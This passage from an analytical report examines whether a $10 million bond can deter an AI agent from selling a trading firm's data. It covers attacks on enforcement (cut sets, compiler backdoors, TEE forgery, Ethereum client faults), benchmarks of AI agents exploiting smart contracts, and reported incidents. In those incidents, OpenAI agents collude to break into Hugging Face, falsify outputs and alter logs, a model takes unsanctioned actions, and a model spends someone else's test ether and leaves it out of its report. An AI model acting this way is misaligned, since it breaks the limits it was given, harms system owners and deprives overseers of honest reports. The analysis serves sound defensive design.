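A political dispute can also disrupt a bond that both sides have honoured. Gibson Dunn notes that OFAC's July action against Iran's central bank followed the breakdown of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran. If the agent's owner is based in a country in dispute with the United States, the bond could be frozen for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. The firm might then need a licence from OFAC to collect after a real breach.

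### Disabling the issuers

Freezes also depend on very few companies. Tether and Circle froze almost 90 percent of the dollar-backed tokens caught after the Binance theft. A blacklist stops only the addresses on it, so if an attack prevents the issuer from adding more, transfers from all other addresses still go through. A defector who isn't yet listed therefore keeps its money if nobody acts, as it does when nobody draws on a standby letter of credit.

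Capturing an issuer would be worse than silencing it. An agent that controlled Circle's blacklist could block the bond contract's address, which would stop any forfeiture in USDC. The agent wouldn't get its bond back, but it could offer to unblock the contract if the firm dropped its claim.

Holding the bond in ether avoids relying on an issuer, but then no issuer can freeze the bond if it escapes forfeiture. The firm could ask for half the bond in ether and half in USDC. Suppose the agent captures Circle and recovers the USDC half, while the rest of the enforcement still works. The agent would still expect to forfeit 0.9 × $5 million = $4.5 million in ether, more than its $4 million gain.

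If the agent instead spends $1 million on the attack that cuts s to 0.2, freezes can protect only the half of the bond held in USDC. They would have to succeed at least one time in three to keep defection unprofitable, compared with one time in six if the whole bond were in USDC. The owner would also have to add ether whenever its price fell.

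## The computing stack beneath automated enforcement

Suppose three of the five trustees agree that the agent sold the trading firm's data, nobody has bribed them, and the bond is still in its contract. Whether the $10 million moves then depends on the computing stack, the layers of software and equipment that a program needs to run. The firm and its trustees control very little of that stack.

### One forfeiture, layer by layer

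The forfeiture takes six steps:

1. The firm's monitoring server records the leak, and the firm sends the evidence to the trustees.
2. Each trustee studies the evidence, checks the proposed transaction on a screen and signs it.
3. One trustee's computer sends the signed transaction over the internet to an Ethereum node.
4. Nodes pass the transaction on until a proposer puts it in a block.
5. Every node runs the contract's code, which checks the three signatures and moves the bond to the firm.
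6. Validators finalise the block about 13 minutes later.

A fault can stop the payment, misdirect it, or reverse it after the firm has received the money.

| Layer | What its failure can do | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract code | Stop or misdirect | Holders of upgrade keys, if there are any |
| Upgrade keys, which can replace the code | Stop or misdirect | The remaining holders, if enough still control their keys |
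| Compiler, which translates the code for the blockchain | Stop or misdirect | Its developers, but only for new contracts |
| Node software | Stop or reverse | The development teams and every operator who installs the update |
| Interfaces, which show trustees what they are signing | Stop or misdirect, as at Bybit | The supplier |
| Operating systems | Stop, or misdirect with stolen keys | The supplier and each machine's administrator |
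| Processors | Stop, or misdirect with stolen keys | The manufacturer, sometimes only with a new chip |
| Hosting | Stop | The hosting company, or customers who move elsewhere |
| Network | Stop | Internet providers |

Reversal is the least likely outcome. It would happen if validators put the payment into a faulty history that users later abandoned.

A repair also has to arrive before the bond unlocks. A hosting company might restore power within hours, but a manufacturer may need years to design and sell a new processor. Every step in the list uses an operating system and a processor, so a flaw in either may let the agent interfere in several places at once.

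### The cheapest set of failures

An attacker doesn't need to defeat the whole stack. It needs only a set of components whose loss stops the forfeiture, which engineers call a cut set. The cost of defeating enforcement is the cost of the cheapest such set. If losing it reduces s to zero, the deterrence condition becomes

G ≤ cost of the cheapest cut set

Suppose the firm builds two paths to forfeiture, each with its own monitor and signing program, but rents space for both from one hosting company. The agent would have to spend the following to disable each component:

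| Component | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $2.5 million | $2.2 million |
| Signing program | $3 million | $2.8 million |
| Shared host | $2 million | The same $2 million |

Disabling both monitors costs $4.7 million, more than the agent's $4 million gain. But disabling the host stops both paths and costs only $2 million, so the agent still nets $2 million. Doubling the strength of both monitors would not change this result.

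If the firm moves path B to a second host that is equally hard to disable, the cheapest attack is to disable both hosts for $4 million. That is just enough to make defection unprofitable, provided the attacker has to pay the full cost for each host. If both hosts use the same management software, an attacker might be able to disable both through one flaw for $2 million.

The firm's estimate is also only an upper limit, because it may have left a cheaper component off the list. A second path can create a new danger if either signing program can release the bond as well as forfeit it, because the agent then has to capture only one of them to get its money back. The backup path should therefore only be able to order forfeiture.

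### An old arithmetic error at Truebit

On 8 January 2026, thieves took 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.4 million, from Truebit, a company that handles costly computations for blockchain applications. According to The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026), the company contacted law enforcement and urged people not to use the affected contract.

The cause was an integer overflow, which DL News describes as a calculation whose result exceeds the largest number the contract can store. The stored value then wraps around, the way a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Truebit's contract sold tokens at a price set by a formula and bought them back. The error let the attacker create huge numbers of tokens for almost nothing and sell them back for ether.

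Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that Truebit's contract dated from 2021 and used an older version of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, which did not check for overflow automatically. It was also one of five contracts whose source code was not publicly verified when they were robbed. Keeping source code private offers little protection, since anyone can download the compiled version from the blockchain, and language models can now search it for errors.

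A bond contract could contain the same mistake. If it multiplied the firm's loss by a penalty rate and the result overflowed, the penalty might come out close to zero. The contract would then return almost the whole bond to the agent, even though the signatures, node software and network had all worked properly.

### Correct source code, faulty translation

Programmers write contracts in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates them into instructions for the blockchain. A fault in the compiler can therefore break a contract whose source code is correct.

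A compiler bug left some contracts written in Vyper, another Ethereum language, without a protection that their source code specified. When a contract pays somebody, it may briefly hand control to the recipient's program, which can call the contract again before the contract has updated its records. Vyper lets programmers prevent this by putting one lock on several functions, so that none of them can be entered until the first call has finished. Three versions of the compiler released in 2021 gave each function a separate lock instead, so a recipient could still enter one function while another was running.

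On 30 July 2023, attackers used this fault against several pools of assets on the exchange Curve Finance. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that they took $70 million and that the loss fell to about $52 million after friendly hackers used the same fault to rescue some of the money.

The Vyperlang team, which maintains the compiler, found that the fault came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. The team had no test for two functions that shared a lock, so it missed the mistake for four months. A later version fixed it, but the team's description of the first repair mentioned only wasted storage space. The developers didn't realise that live contracts were in danger and did not warn the projects that might be using them. Those contracts kept the faulty translation for another 20 months, until the thefts.

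The trading firm should therefore record which compiler version produced its bond contract and follow reports about that version for as long as the bond exists. It should also test the compiled code, because reviewing the source alone would have missed the Vyper fault.

### Thompson's compiler

The Vyper fault was an accident, and anyone could have found it in the compiler's public source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deliberate version that leaves no trace there. He presented it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture for the 1983 Turing Award, which appeared in print in 1984. The attack works as follows:

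1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login. Whenever it compiles that program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code. Whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the original source code.

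Every later compiler built with the installed one contains both changes, even though its source code is clean. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that the same trick could work at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a processor. An agent that planted such a change in a Solidity compiler could make the compiler add a hidden way to release the bond.

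David A. Wheeler developed a reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

The first step produces a program whose bytes may differ from the suspect compiler's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The second step should therefore give exactly the same output as the suspect compiler would if it had not been tampered with. If every byte matches, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source code doesn't.

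The second compiler may have ordinary bugs, as long as they don't affect this test, but it must not contain the same trap. The test also requires that compiling the same source code always produces the same output, and that the computer running the test has not been compromised. An attacker could defeat the test by planting matching changes in both compilers, which is much harder than corrupting one.

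Wheeler's method checks whether a compiler matches its source code, not whether the source code is correct, so it would not have caught the bug in the Vyper compiler.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every case in its model, including those nobody thought to test. For the time-locked bond, an engineer could prove that no sequence of calls can send the money, apart from the caller's fee, anywhere except to the owner or the agreed destinations.

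Verified software has done well in automated testing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers. They found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, only in parts that the proof did not cover.

The result depends on what the proof takes for granted:

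- The specification expresses what the parties wanted. A bond that returns to its owner on 31 December, before the dead man's switch can fire, would satisfy a specification that asked only for repayment on that date.
- The model matches the real machine. A proof that treats numbers as unlimited would miss the kind of overflow that ruined Truebit.
- The compiler preserves what the proof established. A proof about Vyper source code would have assumed that the shared lock worked.
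- The proof checker, node software and processors all work correctly.

These assumptions fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions about code outside the proofs, especially where verified and unverified parts met. Verification removes a large class of mistakes from the contract, but the agent can still attack any layer that the proof assumes is sound.

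Engineers can prove some of these assumptions. The Vyperlang team plans to specify its language precisely and wants to verify the compiled code directly. A proof about compiled code would not depend on the compiler, but it would still depend on the nodes that run the code.

### Who may repair the contract?

Faults in a contract that nobody can change are permanent, as they were in the Vyper contracts. If someone can change the contract, the agent can try to gain control of that person and install a version that returns the bond, much as the Bybit thieves replaced the wallet's program.

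Whether a contract should have upgrade keys depends on the risk that the agent finds a serious fault in it and the risk that the agent captures the keys. Suppose the agent has a 3 percent chance of finding such a fault, and a separate group of five people with upgrade keys would repair half of these faults in time. The risk from faults then falls to 1.5 percent. If any three of the five can change the code, and the agent has a 0.86 percent chance of capturing three because the key holders are independent, the total risk is about 2.3 percent. This is lower than the 3 percent risk without upgrade keys, so in this case the keys are worth having.

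But if there is also a 2 percent chance that one shared flaw exposes every key holder, the chance of capture rises to 2.8 percent and the total to 4.3 percent. The bond would then be safer in a contract that nobody could repair.

Many blockchain applications delay upgrades for a few days so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their funds first. A bond's owner can't be allowed to do this, because a defecting agent could propose a change and withdraw the bond during the delay. The delay should instead give the trustees time to cancel a suspicious upgrade while the bond stays locked.

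Requiring consent from both the firm and the agent's owner would stop either from rewriting the contract alone. However, an owner who notices a fault that benefits them has no reason to approve the repair. Another option is to give key holders only the power to pause the contract, so that they couldn't redirect the money. A pause would then have to extend every deadline that releases the bond. Otherwise, an agent that captured the keys could pause the contract until the bond unlocked.

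The firm can avoid upgrades by using short-term bonds. Each year the owner would post a new bond in a newly reviewed contract built with a current compiler, and the old bond would unlock after its usual waiting period. A fault would still endanger one year's bond, and the owner would bear the cost of keeping two bonds locked during the overlap.

### Secure hardware in the owner's hands

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep programs and data secret even from whoever controls the machine. It can also sign a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. This could let the firm rely on a monitor running on the agent owner's computer.

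In 2025, academic researchers showed in three attacks that somebody with physical access can break this protection cheaply. In each, they placed a small device between the computer and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment cost at less than $50 for one attack, Battering RAM, and about $1,000 for another, WireTap. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap took less than 45 minutes to recover the key that signs attestations.

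The third attack worked on newer servers from Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had suggested it would cost about $170,000. They took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports for unprotected software. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum blocks, could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

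Both manufacturers replied that they do not promise their products will resist such attacks. Intel kept its earlier position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasure. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

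The manufacturers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help the trading firm, which wanted a TEE because it couldn't trust the machine's owner. The owner could spend $1,000 on equipment, forge a report that the monitor was running, and let the agent sell data worth $4 million. An agent without a cooperative owner would have to hire somebody to handle the hardware.

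In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic and proposes proving who manages each machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns. Anyone checking an attestation also checks that its identifier matches a certificate. This extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. A forged report from the agent owner's machine would fail it, because the organisation has not certified that machine's processor. But the design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so the firm would again depend on a data centre and its staff.

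Physical security doesn't remove every risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes an earlier processor flaw, the ÆPIC Leak, that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. It also warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake machine. Users would have no technical way to rule this out, a hardware version of the problem Thompson described in software.

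### Ethereum's hosts and software

Many of the nodes that run the bond contract share hosting companies and software, so a single failure could take more than a third of the stake offline and stop the chain from finalizing blocks.

Neumueller's *Ethereum After the Merge*, a Cambridge study from July 2026, counted about 8,500 nodes, 64 percent of them in data centres. Three hosting companies (Hetzner, Amazon Web Services and OVH) ran about 40 percent of all nodes. If those nodes also held 40 percent of the stake, the failure of all three companies would stop finality.

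Nobody knows how validators are distributed across nodes. The network has about 894,000 validators, or 105 per node on average, but a home node may run one and a staking company's node may run thousands. Four Pillars, a research firm that runs validators itself, estimated that Hetzner hosted 6.5 percent of validators and OVH 5.1 percent. Those figures suggest that hosting companies pose a much smaller danger than the node count implies.

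The Ethereum Foundation (2026) tells institutions that no hosting provider has a dominant share and that separate teams maintain more than five independent clients. Both statements are compatible with the Cambridge figures. But an attacker might disable several providers, and having many clients helps only if validators use them. A provider can also cause an outage through its own rules. Neumueller said in The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) that Hetzner's terms once banned blockchain nodes, though he thought this might have changed.

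Concentration in software is probably more serious. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) used December 2025 records from one of the relays that pass blocks to proposers. Proposers that relied solely on the consensus client Lighthouse accounted for 45 percent of the slots in which the relay received any request. stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* puts Lighthouse's share at about 43 percent. At either share, a Lighthouse fault that took its users offline would stop finality.

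Operators who split a validator's key among themselves may still share a single point of failure in their software. Data Always found that 38 percent of the slots from validators with split keys showed only one consensus client.

Geth's share among execution clients has dropped. It was 84 percent in January 2024, when a bug in the rival client Nethermind took about 8 percent of validators offline, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. By 2026, stake.fish put Geth at about 50 percent and Nethermind at 25 percent. All these shares are estimates, because nobody can tell for certain which client a validator uses, as *Data Methodology* explains.

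With Geth at 50 percent, a fault in it alone could stop finality but could not finalise a wrong history, which requires two-thirds. Geth and Nethermind together exceed two-thirds on stake.fish's figures, and Neumueller found one or the other on 79 percent of nodes. A fault in both could therefore finalise a wrong history, as the shared fault on Holesky nearly did. If the firm's $10 million payment were in that history, it could disappear when users returned to the correct one.

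## How far the designs hold against a highly capable AI agent

Each defence of the trading firm's bond costs the agent something to defeat, and a highly capable agent might be able to pay every time. The argument that no bond can restrain such an agent has four premises:

1. Enforcement depends on a finite number of components.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can disable enough of them at an acceptable cost.
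3. It can do so before the penalty executes.
4. It gains more by defecting than it loses.

An agent that meets all four conditions will defect. The claim that no bond could deter it also requires the attack to reduce s to zero. If the attack costs almost nothing but leaves s at 0.05, a bond of about $89 million would still outweigh the $4 million gain. But at 5 percent interest, that bond would cost its owner $4.4 million a year, so the pessimist can still make the weaker claim that no affordable bond deters the agent.

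### Objections to the four premises

Enforcement depends on a finite number of components, and the agent can choose the easiest ones to defeat, as long as they are enough to stop it. But software alone cannot disable every component. A bank's written promise, a key in a safe and a trustee who answers to a court are physically or legally separate from the agent's computers, so the agent would have to deceive, bribe or hire people to defeat them. This separation is weaker wherever information has to cross it, as when Bybit's signers relied on an altered website.

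How hard the attack is depends on how many systems one agent can reach. An agent runs on someone's computers, and the owner or hosting company can usually shut it down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers an agent that nobody can shut down, either because somebody built it that way or because it escaped and copied itself. The survey cites experiments in which existing models started a copy of themselves on the same machine. Surviving for months on other people's machines while attacking a bank and several trustees would be much harder.

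An agent that needs weeks to prepare may also reveal itself, and the firm can then cut off its access before it has anything to sell. The bond agreement should count tampering with the enforcer as a breach, so that the firm can collect then too. However, an agent that studies the bond contract's public code on its own computer leaves no trace for the firm to find. Monitoring may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts have warned that the company's new model Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

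The agent may depend on the infrastructure it attacks. If the buyer pays in ether and the agent halts Ethereum to save its bond, the agent cannot spend the payment. This is a good reason to doubt that a profit-seeking agent would bring down a whole network, but the firm is still exposed to an agent that suppresses one claim and takes payment in dollars.

### AI agents against smart contracts

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured one part of the second premise, the ability of AI agents to rob smart contracts. It collected 541 past thefts from contracts on nine blockchains and tested agents on 200 of them. Each agent worked on a copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft. The agent knew which function was faulty and the type of flaw, and had 30 minutes to write an attack. Its score was its profit as a share of the original thief's, capped at 100 percent.

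The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7 percent of the profit per case. Its simulated thefts totaled $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The $1 million that an attack costs in the running example would pay for more than 400,000 such attempts by the trading firm's agent. If the bond contract contains a flaw of this kind, the agent may be able to find and exploit it for very little money.

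The same agent was worse at repairs. Its patches stopped the original attack on 47.9 percent of the 94 contracts that somebody could still change, but on only 23.4 percent did they also leave honest transactions working. A firm that relies on upgrade keys can't assume that AI will repair a fault as fast as it finds one.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reported a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. EVMbench, a test from OpenAI and two partners, uses flaws that auditors had found in contract code, and its makers reported that the best agent exploited 72.2 percent of a selected group. Peng and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of these flaws in training, so they gathered 22 real thefts that took place after the release of every model they tested. They gave five agents six hours on each theft, without hints. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the agent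 best at finding flaws identified 65 percent of those it was graded on.

None of the 110 attempts succeeded, but they were five attempts at each of 22 thefts, so they are not independent. Treating the 22 thefts as the sample suggests a true success rate below about 13 percent, compared with about 2.7 percent if all 110 attempts were independent. Even a low success rate matters because a defector needs only one success.

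In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, an agent using GPT-5.4 tried to reproduce 20 thefts in which the attacker had manipulated a price. An attempt counted as successful if it made more than $100. The agent succeeded in 10 cases, but the testers found that it had looked up the original thief's transactions. Once they blocked access to later records, it succeeded in two. When they then gave it guidance based on the same 20 thefts, it succeeded in 14.

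| Test | Help the agent received | Measure of success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberChainBench | Faulty function and type of flaw | Share of the original profit | 43.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, new thefts | None | Any net profit | 0 of 110 |
| a16z crypto, later records blocked | Type of flaw | Profit above $100 | 2 of 20 |
| a16z crypto, with guidance | Lessons from the same thefts | Profit above $100 | 14 of 20 |

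Differences between models cannot explain all of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the same software, scored 37.4 percent on CyberChainBench but made no profit on any of the 22 new thefts, even though it had twelve times as long for each of those. The amount of help an agent gets probably matters more. In the original EVMbench study, hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent, according to Peng and colleagues.

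Memory of past thefts seems to explain less of the models' success, since their exploit scores in CyberChainBench were only 2 to 6 percentage points lower on thefts that took place after their training data ended. The quality of the test cases may also matter. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, found that at least four of the flaws labelled severe in EVMbench could not be exploited in practice.

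Several of the testers have a commercial interest in the results. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, which would suffer if people thought that any AI agent could rob them. Zhou works at BlockSec, a security firm, and Peng did the research as an intern there. Security firms, including OpenZeppelin, have reason to show that human auditors are still necessary. Peng and colleagues published their data and scripts, so others can check the result.

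When a16z crypto's agent failed, it had still identified the weakness but could not turn it into a profitable sequence of steps. It also gave up when it wrongly estimated that an attack wouldn't be profitable, and it persisted longer after the testers lowered the target from $10,000 to $100.

Newer models may have overcome part of this difficulty. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. They work for Anthropic and did not test smart contracts, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also finds a large jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws in code. The newest models in the three smart-contract tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so those results are better read as a minimum for what a leading model can do now. Epoch AI notes that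 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, which limits who can use them against a bond.

These tests cannot be used to estimate the chance that the firm's own contract has a flaw, because they all used contracts with known weaknesses. Nearly all the CyberChainBench thefts took a single transaction. An attack on the firm's bond might involve weeks of work against servers, trustees and a bank, which these tests did not cover.

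### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into some of the company's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that no person directed the intrusion.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly, so they looked for ways to make a false solution pass. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn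 how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they attacked the checking process. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attacks did not improve their scores. Malik's offenders similarly spend money to avoid a fine, and a bonded agent that expects a penalty might respond the same way.

The incident weakens the objection that a single agent's reach is limited, but it also raises a problem for bonds that cover agents individually. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Suppose a thousand agents each have a $10,000 bond, and three of them steal the firm's data for the rest. The group gains $4 million and loses at most $30,000. The owner should instead post one $10 million bond that is forfeited if any of the agents commits a breach.

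Detection was also slow despite the preparation. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, and one of its teams saw some of the activity that month. In early July the company rebuilt the affected system without understanding the wider problem, and the agents soon re-established contact. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the first access. If the trading firm's bond stays locked for 60 days and collection takes 12 of them, collection must start by day 48, so a discovery on day 55 comes a week too late.

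The break-in at Hugging Face came to light much faster, beginning on 11 July and being disclosed by Hugging Face on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced the source. A victim with its own monitoring can therefore notice a break-in that the agent's operator has missed.

The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. In his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood researcher Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained deliberately false outputs. The examples he describes were small tests and easy to notice. The agents altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them change the authoritative record between 7 and 13 July. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents also targeted OpenAI's automated evaluation systems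 on 19 July without affecting the records those systems reviewed. These findings support keeping the firm's logs with someone the agent cannot reach, though a more determined attack might have succeeded.

The incident did not test a forfeiture mechanism, because the agents had no bond to lose and their assignment was to hack something. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals.

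The evidence also has limits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### Unauthorised actions in two other cases

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and allowed it to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions outside that network. The institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and considers this a possible cause. If a bond agreement had the same gap, the trustees would be left arguing over whether the agent had broken any rule. The firm should therefore list the systems and accounts the agent may use and forbid the rest.

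In another case, on 26 June, an OpenAI model in training needed practice currency to pay fees on a test version of Ethereum. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had given it no funded wallet. The model found someone else's wallet, whose key was publicly known, and spent test ether from it. Its recorded reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, included the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

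The model did not mention the wallet in its final report. On 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, OpenAI discovered what had happened, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. By then 91 days had passed, so a bond with a 60-day lock could already have returned to its owner. The firm therefore can't rely on the agent's reports to detect a breach.

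The case shows that an agent may recognise that money belongs to somebody else, decide that taking it does no harm, and take it. It is not evidence that the model could have taken a protected bond, because anyone could have used that key and the tokens had no market value.

### Does the agent have anything to lose?

The agent's owner posted the $10 million bond, so the loss falls on the owner. The deterrence condition assumes that the agent minds this as much as it values the gain. Let v be the weight the agent gives to each dollar its owner loses, compared with a dollar gained from defection. The condition becomes

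G ≤ p · s · v · C + a

With perfect enforcement and no attack, the agent keeps its promise only if 9v is at least 4, so v must be at least about 0.44. If the agent cares only about finishing its task, v may be close to zero, and then even a bond that the enforcer always collects would not deter it. An owner could try to train the agent to care about the bond, but the firm would find it hard to check whether the training worked.

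Even when the agent is indifferent to the penalty, the bond can still influence the owner, so it matters whether the penalty survives. Suppose supervision costs $500,000 a year and cuts the chance of a leak from 10 to 2 percent. If forfeiture always executes once somebody proves the breach, supervision saves the owner an expected 0.08 × 0.9 × $10 million = $720,000, which is more than it costs. If the agent's attack on the enforcer reduces s to 0.2, the saving falls to $144,000 and the owner is better off not supervising.

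A bond can also compensate victims even if it deters no one. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) is one of several recent proposals for bonds or insurance to cover harm that agents cause.

An agent with its own wallet might have more reason to care about forfeiture, especially if it needs the money to pay for computing, but it also has to know what it owns. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which bought cryptocurrency tokens and gave them to users, gave away 52 million of them by mistake. Its operator told SolanaFloor that a crash had erased its memory of its balance, so it mistook its entire holding for a small new purchase. ForkLog reports that it kept giving tokens away in the following hours, but that was its job, so this is weak evidence about how agents respond to losses. The memory loss is a good reason to put the terms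 of a bond in the agent's permanent instructions instead of relying on its memory of a conversation.

An agent that doesn't share its owner's interests could also try to steal the bond. If capturing three trustees would let it send the $10 million anywhere, and it has a 2.8 percent chance of capturing them (the earlier figure for trustees with a possible shared flaw), the attempt is worth an expected $280,000 to the agent even if it never sells any data. Doubling the bond would double that amount. A contract that can pay only the owner or an agreed recipient removes most of this incentive, unless the agent can change the contract or control a recipient's account.

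### What helps the $10 million bond

Suppose the agent does value the bond in full. Its $1 million attack reduces s to 0.2, so defection has an expected cost of $2.8 million and a gain of $4 million. The available designs change different parts of that calculation:

| Design | What it raises | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Standby letter payable to an outside trustee | s, because the firm need not make the demand | The trustee never learns of the leak |
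| Forfeiture by default | s, if the attack only silences the firm | Forged signals |
| Longer lock on the bond | s, and a if the agent has to keep blocking the claim | Permanent loss of the evidence |
| Trustees with separate software and hosts | Both, because the agent needs several attacks | A flaw in something they still share |
| Freeze by a token issuer | s, if the issuer acts in time | A quick exchange into ether |

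Suppose the firm sends hourly copies of its logs to a trustee who can draw on a standby letter of credit. If this second route works in half of the cases where the first fails, s rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the expected cost of defection rises to $6.4 million. The agent could spend another $1.5 million to disable the second route. That would return s to 0.2, but the agent would have spent $2.5 million on attacks, so defection would have an expected cost of $4.3 million, which is still more than the agent would gain from it.

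Cheaper attacks could reverse this result. If better AI cut both attack costs by 90 percent, disabling both routes would cost $250,000, and the expected cost of defection would fall to $2.05 million. As a approaches zero, the bond deters the agent only if s stays above about 0.44. Defences that only add to the hacking required will lose value as AI makes hacking cheaper. A bank's independent promise or a trustee's own investigation should remain more effective, as long as the agent cannot cheaply deceive the people involved.

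In some cases, raising s or a doesn't help enough. If a leak can be proved at most 30 percent of the time, the agent's expected loss from a $10 million bond is only $3 million, even if forfeiture is certain to execute once the leak is proved. If the data is worth $20 million, the bond is too small even when the enforcer always collects it. Raising a also has no effect on an agent that finds an easy way around every defence at once, and an agent that doesn't care about the bond won't be deterred by a higher s.

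The firm can then try to reduce G by giving the agent less to steal. If it releases the order data in four batches, each worth $1 million to a buyer, the agent would lose money by launching its original attack to sell only one batch. This works only if the agent can't keep all four batches and sell them together.
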